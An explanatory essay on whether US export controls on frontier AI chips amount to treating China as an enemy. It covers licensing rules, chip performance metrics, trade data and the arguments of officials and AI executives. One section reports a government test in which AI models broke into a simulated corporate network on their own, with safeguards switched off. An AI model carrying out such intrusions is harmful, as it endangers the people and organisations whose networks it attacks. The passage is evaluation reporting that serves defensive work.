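# Do export controls on AI chips require treating China as an enemy?

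## Chip export controls and ordinary trade with China: the basics

An export control forbids selling or sending a listed item abroad without a government licence. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such controls to frontier chips, the data-centre processors that companies use to train and run the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The controls mainly target China. Most other trade between the two countries continues. American farmers sell China soybeans, American manufacturers sell it aircraft parts and medicines, and Chinese factories supply American shops with phones and toys.

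The US and Chinese governments disagree about whether refusing to sell China one product, while selling it nearly everything else, is a hostile act. In *Remarks of Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2023), Kendler, who then oversaw export licensing at the US Commerce Department, denied any wish to decouple from China (to cut economic ties across the board) or to hinder its growth. She described the chip rules as a "scalpel" for slowing China's military modernisation. She also said that the Chinese government sees them as an economic measure meant to hold China back. How well either description fits depends a good deal on how the controls work and how much trade they leave unrestricted.

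### How a licence works

Three US departments restrict dealings with foreigners, each under its own law. The Treasury runs economic sanctions, the State Department licenses weapons exports, and the Commerce Department licenses exports of commercial goods that are not weapons but could help to make or improve them (Cremean 2025, *AI Export Controls*). AI chips fall under Commerce. Congress gave the department its present powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules, decides on licences and investigates violations.

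The Commerce system covers dual-use items, meaning items with both civilian and military uses. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* uses a somewhat wider legal definition, covering items that have civilian applications as well as "military, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, or law-enforcement-related applications". A frontier chip easily meets that test because the same processor can serve a chatbot or a weapons laboratory.

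Congress also put the purposes of the controls into law. Under the U.S. Code, the government may restrict items that would add significantly to the military potential of "any other country" if the result would harm American security. The law names no country and requires no finding of hostility. Officials must first weigh the effect on the American economy, and they may go no further than necessary. One of the listed purposes is to preserve the "qualitative military superiority" of the United States, a goal about relative strength that a government could pursue against a state that had never threatened anyone.

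An exporter first looks up its product on the Commerce Control List, which gives each controlled item a classification number (3A090 for advanced AI chips, 4A090 for computers containing them). It then checks the destination, because BIS sorts countries into groups with different rules. It also checks whether the buyer is on BIS's Entity List, which names companies and individuals who need a licence for specified items. BIS can add a firm to this list without changing the rules for the firm's country. Steinfeld's law-review article *Chips, China and Choke Points* traces the Chinese cases: the telecoms company ZTE in 2016, for re-exporting goods to Iran; its larger competitor Huawei in 2019; and the chipmaker SMIC in December 2020, over concerns about its links to the military.

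If the exporter needs a licence, the outcome depends heavily on the review policy. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the licence unless they find a reason to refuse. A presumption of denial reverses that default, and few companies bother to apply. Case-by-case review, in which officials judge each application on its merits, lies between the two. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) required a licence to send advanced chips to many countries, including Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, but gave most of them a presumption of approval. It applied a presumption of denial to Macau, to Country Group D:5, which includes China, and to companies elsewhere whose parent is headquartered in one of those places. A Chinese-owned data centre in Germany therefore faced the same presumption as one in Shanghai.

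China is in Country Group D:5, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists under the heading "U.S. Arms Embargoed Countries" in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. BIS takes the membership from the State Department. The American arms embargo on China dates from 1989, when the Chinese government crushed the Tiananmen protests. Russia, Iran and North Korea are also in the group, but so are Haiti and the Central African Republic, which Washington does not regard as military threats. Membership means that the United States will not sell a country weapons, but it doesn't by itself show why.

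The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified treating chips somewhat like weapons in China's case by citing civil-military fusion, China's policy of sharing technology between its civilian firms and its armed forces. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the first of the chip rules, cited the policy as part of a defence build-up contrary to American interests. Kendler explained that if the state deliberately blurs the line between commercial and military programmes, and can demand help from companies that have little choice but to agree, a promise to keep a chip in civilian hands is less reliable than it would be elsewhere. The presumption of denial therefore covers the whole country and not only its army, so it also affects a great many buyers with no military business.

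Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS also claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Factories in Taiwan make most of the chips in question, so an ordinary control on shipments from the United States would miss them. Steinfeld counts eight versions of the rule, most of them written after 2018, and attributes much of the control system's current reach to it. Steinfeld also says that controls on chip technology for China barely existed a decade ago.

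### Why AI needs the chips

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that turns an input into an output by multiplying and adding them. A model requires chips for two jobs.

Training means finding good values for a model's weights. A developer feeds the model huge amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, wired together and running for weeks or months. Once training is finished, anyone who has the model file can copy it at almost no cost.

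Running a model to answer requests is called inference. Each conversation, image analysis or programming task occupies chips for some time, so a country's stock of chips limits how many copies of a model can work at once. A government could download an excellent model for free if its makers have released it, and still lack the compute (processing power) to run it for a million users or across an army's intelligence service.

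The same hardware does both jobs. As Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), both mainly involve multiplying large tables of numbers, and graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed for drawing images, do thousands of those multiplications in parallel. The paper also reports that the computing demands of large models double every six to ten months, considerably faster than the chips improve. Developers make up the difference by buying more chips.

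In its 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security expressed concern that China was seeking chips for the "development and deployment" of AI models, and tied those models to nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and high-tech surveillance. It also claimed that China's goal was to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies, although the statute authorizing the rule does not mention any particular country's aims.

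### Measuring a chip

A control list needs a test that an exporter can apply to a data sheet. For AI chips the main one is total processing performance (TPP), which Del Sozzo and colleagues give as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. That counts as two steps of arithmetic, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. Chips can work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and multiplying by the bit length stops a maker from changing the score just by quoting a different precision. If a chip scores differently at different precisions, the highest score counts.

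Take Nvidia's H100, released in 2022 and for some time the standard chip for training frontier models. Glenn K. Lockwood's *peak FLOPS*, an engineer's reference page, supplies the parts. The chip has 528 units for this kind of arithmetic (Nvidia calls them tensor cores), each of which performs 512 multiply-accumulate operations per tick of a clock that ticks 1.83 billion times a second. That makes about 494.7 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. So:

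TPP = 2 × 494.7 × 16 ≈ 15,830

NVIDIA's own figures allow a rough check. The company says 256 linked H100s reach one exaFLOP, a billion billion operations a second, on 8-bit numbers. That total assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros and doubles the nominal speed. The American rules don't count that doubling. Dividing by 256, halving the result and multiplying by 8 gives about 15,600, which is close enough because NVIDIA's total is rounded.

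The original rule set the threshold at 4,800, and the H100 scored more than three times that. In 2022 the control applied only if a chip could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, so Nvidia released the A800 and H800, which were nearly the same processors with slower connections. A year later, BIS restricted those chips too. It also began to use performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area, so that buyers could not avoid the limit by combining many small, efficient chips instead of using a few large ones.

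TPP measures only arithmetic performance. As Del Sozzo and colleagues point out, it doesn't account for how much memory a chip has or how fast data moves in and out of it, and both matter a great deal for AI. They matter especially for running models, where a processor often sits idle until the weights arrive. A chip with a modest TPP and fast memory can therefore serve users better than its score suggests.

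### The rules since 2022

BIS has rewritten the chip controls roughly once a year. The main steps were these:

- October 2022: the Bureau of Industry and Security imposed the first controls on advanced AI chips for China, and on items bound for Chinese supercomputers.
- October 2023: the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the technical limits, which brought in the A800 and H800, and extended the licence requirement to many countries besides China.
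- December 2024: BIS added more than 140 names to the Entity List and, as Steinfeld records, put controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on.
- January 2025: in the AI diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security widened the chip controls into a worldwide licensing scheme and for the first time controlled the weights of some AI models; in May the new Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.
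- January 2026: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions.
- November 2026: BIS required a licence for chips going to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies, wherever the data centre stands, and formally rescinded most of the diffusion rule.

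The last step deals with remote access, which means renting computing power in a data centre abroad without owning the chips. A Chinese company that rents time on chips in Malaysia imports nothing, so a control on shipments to China does not apply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presented the change as bringing rented access into line with the existing limits on physical shipments. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.

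Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes a progressive expansion of the controls since 2022, "albeit in fits and starts", aimed at limiting the computing power available to Chinese companies for both military and civilian purposes. The controls have expanded, but the events of 2026 don't fit that description neatly. In January the government opened a path for selling China a chip with more than three times the performance that had triggered the 2022 ban, and in November it restricted the renting of chips that might be no more powerful. Whatever theory of China lies behind the controls, they have been shaped by two administrations and have changed direction at least once.

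### What the two countries still trade

The United States and China traded more than $400 billion of goods in 2025, while frontier chips were under tight export controls. According to the US Census Bureau, American goods exports to China were about $106 billion and imports from China were about $308 billion. Both were well below their 2024 levels of roughly $143 billion and $439 billion, because the two governments spent much of 2025 raising tariffs on each other. A trade truce has since suspended some of those tariffs.

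Most trade between the United States and China has no connection with computing. The United States sells China soybeans and other farm products, aircraft and engines, machinery, medicines, and oil and gas products. It buys phones, laptops, batteries, toys, furniture and clothing. The United States buys more goods from China than it sells, but it sells more services than it buys. Trade in services is smaller, and the US surplus was about $30 billion in 2024. It comes from Chinese students paying American tuition fees, Chinese tourists visiting, and Chinese firms paying to use American software and patents.

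Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI processors, reported about $17 billion of revenue from China, including Hong Kong, in the financial year that ended in January 2025. That is more than American farmers earned from soybean sales to China in 2024, and it equals about 3 percent of that year's two-way goods trade between the United States and China. The comparison is loose because Nvidia's figure includes chips for video games, and because processors shipped directly from Taiwan to China don't appear in American export statistics. More important, the $17 billion covers only sales that the rules allowed. Measuring how much trade the controls blocked would require knowing what other chips China would have bought without them, and no company's accounts record that.

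Still, the small share of trade affected supports part of the official American description of the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its 2023 rule that it had sought not to "unduly interfere with commercial trade", and most of that trade did continue. But losing even a small share of trade can matter a great deal to a country, and China's leaders have made AI a national priority.

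### Rival, adversary, enemy

Much of the argument over chips depends on what kind of state the United States takes China to be, and people on all sides use "rival", "adversary" and "enemy" interchangeably, though the words mean different things. A rival is a state that competes for markets, influence or technical leadership. An adversary is a state one expects to work against one's security. An enemy is a state one treats as hostile in all dealings. Japan was a rival of the United States in the chip industry in the 1980s, while American troops defended it. The Soviet Union was an adversary during the Cold War, but the United States sold it grain.

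American officials have used the milder and harsher words at the same time. The Biden administration preferred "competitor". Kendler quoted Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, using that term and saying that the two countries have a substantial trade and investment relationship. Yet Kendler closed the same speech by warning about "adversaries and bad actors" who would use new technology to improve their militaries. Sullivan had gone further in September 2022, a few weeks before the first chip rule. In a passage that Steinfeld quotes, he described technology controls as a strategic asset that could "impose costs on adversaries" and in time degrade their battlefield capabilities. Sullivan named no country, but Steinfeld thinks he was describing the purpose of the chip controls on China, and the timing strongly supports that reading.

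"Adversary" is also a legal term outside the export rules. The Commerce Department keeps a list of "foreign adversaries" for separate regulations on foreign technology in American networks, and China has been on it since the first Trump administration drew it up. Congress used the same phrase in the 2024 law that required the sale of TikTok, the Chinese-owned video service, and President Trump's investment policy memorandum of February 2025 counted China among the foreign adversaries. The presumption of denial for chips is instead tied to the arms-embargo group, so removing China from every list of adversaries would not change which chips need a licence.

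"Enemy" is the term officials use least of the three, and it has the narrowest meaning in American law. Under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, it applies only to states with which the United States is at war. Short of war, the closest thing to treating a country as an enemy in trade is a general embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security notes two, against Cuba and Iran, which the Treasury administers. The controls on Russia since 2022 come fairly close to an embargo. Kendler described the allied controls as "essentially a blanket denial" of the technologies Russia needs to rebuild its weapons, and contrasted them with the more selective approach to China.

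## The case for restricting frontier chips while other trade stays open

A government that refuses to sell one product and keeps selling the rest needs a reason that covers the product and leaves the rest alone. Some supporters of the chip controls find it in what the chips can do for an army, whatever that army's government intends. They seldom set out the whole argument in one place, but the same steps recur in speeches, essays and interviews:

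1. Compute is a main input to AI. It largely determines how capable a model developers can train and how many copies they can run.
2. The same chips and the same models serve civilian, military and cyber work.
3. Once a chip has left the country, the seller cannot check what the buyer does with it.
4. A head start in AI gives a country and its allies time to prepare defences.
5. Few firms make the chips, so a refusal to sell really does leave the buyer with less.

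If all five premises hold, the United States can delay another country's military use of AI by withholding chips, and the delay is worth having. None of the premises refers to China, but one refers to defences, which only makes sense if somebody might attack.

### What the chips buy

In *We are near the end of the exponential*, a podcast interview from February 2026, Patel asked Dario Amodei what AI companies are scaling up. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, answered with a hypothesis he has held since 2017, that about seven inputs matter much more than clever techniques. The first is raw compute. The others are the quantity and quality of data, the length of training, a suitable training goal, and two technical matters of numerical stability. Chip controls affect compute directly and the length of training indirectly, but do not affect the others.

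Amodei also said that results in maths contests are log-linear in training time, which means that each doubling of the time adds about the same number of points. If compute as a whole behaves that way, then roughly:

score = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

where a and b are constants for a given task. Suppose controls hold a country to a tenth of its rival's compute. Its best model then scores b points lower, and the gap stays at b points as both sides grow. The number of copies follows a simpler rule, since a tenth of the chips can run about a tenth of the copies. By this reckoning, chip controls should limit how widely a country can use AI more than they limit the quality of its best model.

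The Chinese developer DeepSeek cast some doubt on the premise in January 2025 by coming close to American frontier models in some respects and at lower cost. Amodei replied in an essay that week. According to the extracts in *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a forum page, he expected AI smarter than almost all humans to need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. One forum reader objected that China could steal the first such models almost immediately, but also gave the best reply, that China would probably still lack the chips to run enough copies. About a week later Amodei told Schneider, who hosts the ChinaTalk podcast, that Chinese companies would stay near the frontier only if they could get far more chips.

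### A cyber test from December 2026

A programmer who hunts for flaws in software and a spy who wants to exploit them need much the same skill. The best recent example is the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had three of OpenAI's general-purpose models try to break into a simulated company network without human help. Unlike in an earlier test, it did not plant a weak route for the models to find.

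Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra got into the network on all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that ran to the end. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though the AI Security Institute thought that more time or computing might have helped. Both Astra models treated the network as an open research problem, testing hypotheses and building their own tools. No model had finished the institute's earlier, weaker network until April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the institute.

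Conditions in the December runs favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, the network had automated defences but no security staff watching it, and a setup mistake gave the models access to some internal systems from the start, though no passwords. The runs therefore resemble an attack by an intruder who already has a foothold and isn't being pursued. They can't show how the models would do against a security team that responds.

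The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute sees cyberattack ability emerging as a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy, not from special training. This matters for the dual-use argument because, if the institute is right, a developer can't easily build a first-rate programming model that lacks the raw ability to break into networks, and can only add safeguards afterwards. A country that imports chips to build better office software would also gain some offensive capability, even if it didn't seek it.

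The cost figures give less support to chip controls. The median cost of a successful GPT-6.2 Astra run was about $168, so a million dollars would pay for nearly 6,000 of them. That is a good reason to care how much compute an attacker has. But one break-in needs hardly any compute, and an intelligence service that already had such a model could run it on a small stock of old or smuggled chips. Controls could delay the training of the model and limit the number of attacks, but they could not prevent a handful of them.

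### Checking use after the sale

OpenAI runs its Astra models on computers it controls. It can refuse requests, monitor customers and, as Thesis9 describes, vet the security professionals who want fuller access to the models' hacking abilities. A company that sells a chip loses this control over how it is used. The new owner can train a translation model one week and a missile-guidance model the next, and an inspector who counts the processors can't tell which. Engineers can design a chip that reports its location, but that doesn't show what the chip is being used for.

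A licence can require the buyer to promise civilian use only, but civil-military fusion makes such a promise hard to rely on in China, as Kendler argued. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei extends the worry to data centres that foreign companies build in undemocratic countries, whose governments could seize them and use the AI inside. He thinks this danger is smaller than the one from China, which develops its own frontier models.

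Rented computing fits the premise less well. A cloud company that rents out chips still owns them, can cut off a customer, and could in principle learn a good deal about what the customer is doing. Even so, Amodei asked Washington in his September essay to crack down on remote access to data centres outside China as well as on smuggling, according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Supporters of the November 2026 rule on remote access therefore need a further argument, perhaps that cloud companies don't check their customers closely enough or that customers can hide behind shell companies.

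### What a head start is for

Early in 2026, Amodei told the news site Axios, in remarks that Finviz reposted, that cutting off China's chip supply "gives us the time and the buffer to deal with these dangers properly." Supporters want to use that time in two ways.

One benefit of a lead in AI is that defenders who get a strong model before attackers do can use it to find and fix holes in their own networks. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes how the UK's AI Security Institute applies this idea to open-weight models, which anyone can download and whose developers can't reliably monitor or limit their use. The institute treats the time these models take to catch up with the best closed models as a period in which defenders can prepare. It measured the lag at 6 to 10 months in 2025 and has since found narrower gaps, though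 it warns that open models may not match the latest jumps so quickly. This is only a rough guide to any American lead over China, because it compares open models with closed ones rather than comparing countries. Still, it suggests that defenders have months to prepare, and a large organisation can easily spend that long patching its computers.

A comfortable lead could also let a country slow down. Amodei told Schneider he worries that if the two countries are level at every stage, each will find it rational to keep pushing ahead whatever the risks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed a similar slowdown for the industry, asking developers to improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can catch up.

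Both uses depend on what the leader does next. American companies could instead spend the extra months building still stronger models, and the American armed forces could spend them preparing to attack. Chip controls can at most provide time, and whether they do is an empirical question. No export rule can commit anyone to using that time for defence.

### Few sellers, for now

The United States can restrict frontier chips effectively only because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of these chips, and the foreign direct product rule already covers the Taiwanese factories that make them. In his January essay, Amodei called chips and the tools for making them the "single greatest bottleneck" to powerful AI, and said China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity. Chinese companies do make AI chips, but Amodei claims they can't make enough good ones.

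He also expects the critical period for building powerful AI to fall within those same years. If so, the scarcity would last about as long as necessary. But on this argument, the case for refusing to sell weakens as Chinese factories improve and disappears once China can supply itself. At that point, someone who supports the controls purely because of what the chips can do should be willing to drop them, while someone who supports them because China is an enemy would have no reason to.

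### Why "dual-use" is not enough

Many ordinary goods have both civilian and military uses, so dual use alone can't justify restricting only chips. Trucks can carry vegetables or shells, steel goes into bridges and warships, diesel powers tractors and tanks, and soldiers eat the same bread as civilians. A seller of steel, like a seller of chips, can't track where all of it ends up. If dual use were a sufficient reason to refuse a sale, the United States would have to stop selling China nearly everything, which would amount to an embargo.

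Congress seems to have anticipated this, since the export control statute refers to items that would add significantly to another country's military potential, which makes the size of the military gain relevant. The product must also be scarce, with only a few suppliers who can agree to withhold it. And the buyer must lack substitutes, because a country that can make the product itself, or do the job some other way, loses little when someone refuses to sell.

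Steel and trucks matter to an army at least as much as computers do, but refusing to sell them to China would achieve nothing. China makes more than half of the world's steel and builds trucks by the million.

Near the end of his time as national security adviser, Jake Sullivan described a very similar filter in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan at the Brookings Institution* (Sullivan, 2024). Before controlling a technology, he said, officials asked whether it was, or would become, foundational to national security, and whether the United States had a distinct advantage in it that competitors would try hard to close. They also asked whether those competitors had immediate substitutes, from their own industry or from other countries, and how broad a coalition Washington could build and keep around the control. The coalition question is about scarcity, because a product stops being scarce once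 an ally decides to sell it.

The size of the gain is the hardest of these to establish. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) fairly asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model turns into military domination, and why anyone should treat models as decisive when factories, energy, minerals, logistics and alliances also win wars. The Zero Energy test demonstrates one ability that any intelligence service would want, but nobody has measured how much that ability would matter in a war against an opponent with its own models and patched networks.

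### Four goods

Here is how soybeans, phones, medicines and frontier chips come out, taking China as the buyer and the United States as the seller:

| Good | Military gain for the buyer | Scarcity | Substitutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soybeans | Very small | Low; many countries grow them | Brazilian soybeans, other animal feed |
| Phones | Small | Low | China's own phones |
| Medicines | Small for most drugs | Low for old drugs, high for some patented ones | Often a generic, sometimes nothing |
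| Frontier chips | Probably large, though hard to measure | High | Weaker Chinese chips, in limited numbers |

Soybeans are an easy case for keeping trade open. Armies need food, but China feeds most of its imported soybeans to pigs and poultry and can buy them from Brazil, so an American refusal to sell would mainly hurt American farmers.

Phones are an odd comparison with chips because the trade runs mostly the other way, with Americans buying phones assembled in China. The security question is therefore what a Chinese-made device might do inside the United States, which Sullivan treated as a separate matter in 2024. He defended keeping Huawei equipment out of telecoms networks and restricting cars that receive daily software updates from China and send data back, citing the risk to sensitive data and critical infrastructure. So the United States applies at least two separate security tests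 to trade with China, one for what it sells and another for what it connects to.

A new cancer drug, like a frontier chip, may have a single maker and no substitute. Only its small military value keeps it off the control list. A government that restricted goods simply because it held a monopoly on them would end up withholding those that civilians would be harmed most by losing. The case for restricting a good therefore depends on all three considerations being met.

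Frontier chips meet all three, though not perfectly. The military gain is hard to measure, and Chinese chips are a partial substitute that is likely to improve. The four goods also differ greatly from one another. The answers would be much less clear for fast memory, gaming processors and chipmaking machines, which are the goods officials argue about.

The table also doesn't show which countries should be refused. Frontier chips would still be scarce and bring a large military gain if the buyer were Britain instead of China, yet the United States is happy to sell them to Britain. The argument therefore needs a claim about the buyer, and both of the best-known advocates of this position make one.

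### Sullivan's version

In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, a speech at the Brookings Institution six months after the first chip rule, Sullivan (2023) said that the United States was protecting its most important technologies with "a small yard and high fence", meaning strict controls on a small set of goods. He said the controls would stay narrowly focused on technology that "could tilt the military balance", and he rejected Beijing's description of them as a technology blockade. "We are not cutting off trade," he added, noting that US-China trade had set a record the year before.

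Sullivan said the measures were aimed at "a small number of countries intent on challenging us militarily". That is a claim about intentions, which the statute doesn't require. In October 2024 he said that it makes no sense to sell advanced technologies to countries that "could use them to gain military advantage", which is a claim only about capability. He didn't remark on the change and may have meant nothing by it, but the two statements give different reasons for the controls, and the later one is much closer to the five premises.

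Sullivan's 2024 speech is also his clearest statement about the rest of trade. He called it a mistake to return to the Cold War pattern of "almost no trade" between geopolitical rivals, because the American and Chinese economies are now so intertwined. But he thought that the open trade of the 1990s was over too, and that policy had to "meet somewhere in the middle". Martin Chorzempa, a trade researcher interviewed by the student news service Medill on the Hill, found the speech's tone more moderate and realistic than that of Sullivan's earlier remarks. In the same article, Robert Shaw, an export control specialist, traced the approach to President Obama, whose reforms loosened controls in general and tightened them on a select group of technologies.

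Other trade is not entirely open, however. In the same speech, Sullivan defended new tariffs on Chinese goods in strategic sectors. He said China was producing far more solar cells, lithium-ion batteries and electric vehicles than it needed and driving foreign manufacturers out of business. His reasons were economic, but a Chinese battery exporter might still see little benefit in the "small yard" limit on technology controls.

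Sullivan had critics on both sides. Bloomberg's *Biden Trade Curbs Helped Stop Another China Shock, Sullivan Says* (2024) mentions countries and companies that accused Washington of moving the goalposts by widening its restrictions. In a reply published by Brookings, Oren Cass, who runs the conservative think tank American Compass, complained that the policy was too narrow and called decoupling essential.

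### Amodei's version

Amodei makes almost the same distinction. In the February 2026 interview, Patel suggested that the world has generally done well to spread useful technology, even to people with authoritarian governments, and that engaging with China from the 1970s had left more than a billion people better off. In reply, Amodei imagined a world in which AI produces cures for diseases. "The cures are fine to sell to authoritarian countries," he said, but the chips, the data centres and the AI industry itself are not.

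Patel pressed Amodei on what the Chinese people would lose. Amodei answered that economic growth will come easily once powerful AI exists, and that the hard part will be political freedom and a fair distribution of the benefits. This may be true of the world as a whole, but it holds for people in China only if the cures and whatever else AI produces reach them. Amodei's version of the case therefore needs trade in other goods to answer Patel's question, not just as a concession to farmers and drug companies.

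A month earlier, Amodei had sounded much harsher. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he compared selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing had made the missile casings. Earlier that month, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he had said that shipping Nvidia's H200 would be "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'*, 2026).

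The two statements are easy enough to reconcile as policies. The United States doesn't sell nuclear weapons even to Britain or Japan, and it trades freely with both. In the essay, Amodei was also answering the commercial argument that America "wins" if the world builds its AI on American technology. With the Boeing joke, he was mocking a seller so pleased with his market share that he forgets what he is selling.

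The choice of North Korea is harder to reconcile with the February interview. The United States has almost no trade with North Korea, so the comparison likens China to an enemy as well as chips to a weapon. Amodei also doesn't treat chips like warheads. He told Patel that it would be great to build data centres in Africa, as long as China doesn't own them, and nobody would say that about nuclear weapons. He worries about a particular kind of government having the chips.

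In the interview he gave three reasons for not wanting China to have powerful AI on equal terms. The first is that two evenly matched powers might each expect to win a war, and so start one. The second is that governments could use AI to oppress their own people. The third is that he wants democracies to hold "the stronger hand" when countries negotiate the rules for AI. Only the fear of war belongs to the dual-use argument. The concern about repression would justify withholding chips even from a dictatorship with no army.

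Amodei denies any "animus" towards China in the essay. He says he singles it out because it combines skill in AI with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state, and he told Patel that his worry is about the government, "not about the people". NBC DFW reported that a year earlier he had written that he did not see the developers at DeepSeek "themselves as adversaries". But in the essay he also favours helping democracies' intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", which treats those governments as adversaries. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, notes that Amodei has since told CBS News he has "a hawkish position on China", while insisting that he doesn't want an AI cold war. Amodei supports restricting chips while selling other things, but his reasons go well beyond the chips'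 military uses.

Amodei also has money at stake. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and other Chinese developers, and it sells AI to the American defence and intelligence services. In his January 2025 essay, he said that companies in democracies "must have better models than those in China" if democracies are to prevail, and chip controls help them do so. Karpf (2026), who argues against self-regulation by AI companies in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the AI race and preparing to go public.

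Anthropic's commercial incentives are mixed, since Nvidia, which loses sales under the controls, is a major investor in the company, according to Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026). A commercial motive wouldn't make the argument wrong, and Sullivan, who had no AI models to sell, arrived at nearly the same policy. But such a motive is a reason to look for independent evidence on the claims that suit Anthropic, especially that China is years behind in chips and that the next few years will be decisive.

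## The case that China is an adversary and controls should follow from that

Sullivan and Amodei both tried to argue from what frontier chips can do, but ended up adding a claim about China. Other supporters of the controls start with that claim. *A Hard Break from China* (2023), from Oren Cass's think tank American Compass, calls the country an "authoritarian adversary" and Sullivan's narrow focus on military technology naive. In *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake* (2025), Smith and Burack of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, ask why a country that is winning a race would give its "top adversary" what it needs to catch up. The bipartisan House Select Committee on China, chaired by Republican John Moolenaar, takes much the same view in its letters and reports.

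In April 2026, Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, appeared before the committee and urged Congress not to "arm the enemy." He likened selling China frontier chips to selling the Soviets rockets during the moon race, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026).

### Why a civilian buyer doesn't count as civilian

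The argument begins with Chinese law. Moolenaar said in a 2026 statement from the House Select Committee on China that the Chinese Communist Party's security laws bind Chinese companies even when they operate abroad. He wrote in a January 2026 letter to the Commerce Secretary that these laws compel every organisation to cooperate with state intelligence (House Select Committee on China, 2026).

The argument also relies on civil-military fusion, because a duty to help spies isn't quite a duty to help the army. American Compass' late 2025 paper *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* quotes a State Department summary of the policy. According to the summary, Xi Jinping personally supervises the policy, which draws on universities, joint research institutes and private firms to build future military systems, often without their knowledge or consent. If so, a Chinese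 manager who wants nothing to do with the army can't guarantee that the army won't benefit.

American Compass concludes that the distinction between civilian and military buyers is "meaningless", and that any export of advanced AI chips to China "must be understood as supporting its military". The support could be direct, if the army gets the chips, or indirect, if Chinese AI companies use them to build models that the army adopts. American Compass therefore gives promises of civilian use no weight, which goes well beyond Kendler, who only called them less reliable in China.

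The committee's main example is DeepSeek. Moolenaar's letter cites documents Nvidia gave the committee that describe how Nvidia's engineers helped DeepSeek train its V3 model efficiently on H800s, the chips designed to fit the 2022 limits. The training took about 2.8 million chip-hours, equivalent to 2,000 chips running for two months. DeepSeek was on no American blacklist at the time and looked like a civilian laboratory. The letter says that Chinese military hospitals and mobilisation planners have since reportedly begun using its models, and that procurement documents suggest wider use in command and intelligence work.

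Moolenaar concludes that sales to apparently civilian buyers in China will "inevitably" break the ban on military use. He welcomed the January 2026 rule that requires exporters of Nvidia's H200 to certify that the chips won't serve military users. But he wanted the Commerce Department to enforce it strictly, even if that meant no H200s could go to China.

DeepSeek seems a better example of dual use than of military-civil fusion. Anyone can download its models, so a Chinese military hospital could use them without any law forcing DeepSeek to help, and so could an Indian or Iranian one. Moolenaar's letter doesn't describe any order from the army to the company, but he could fairly reply that his argument doesn't need one. If a civilian laboratory's work reaches the army anyway, chips that strengthen the laboratory also strengthen the army, even if the laboratory promises to use them only for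 civilian purposes.

### Industries that moved to China

These writers also distrust China as a customer, for reasons that have little to do with its military. American Compass describes a pattern it calls "Acquire → Indigenize → Dominate → Weaponize", in which Chinese firms obtain foreign technology through joint ventures or forced transfers, develop their own versions, and use subsidies to drive out foreign competitors. The government later uses their market dominance as leverage. The paper's examples include solar panels, where China's share of the world market passed 80 percent by 2021, and lithium-ion batteries, where it has about 75 percent of production.

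*A Hard Break from China* describes General Electric's joint venture with Avic, a state-owned company that makes China's most advanced military aircraft. To supply parts for the C919, China's first large commercial jet, General Electric agreed to share its most sophisticated aircraft electronics with the venture. Smith and Burack expect Nvidia to end up like the Western companies that were "chewed up and spit out" after they traded technology for access to the Chinese market.

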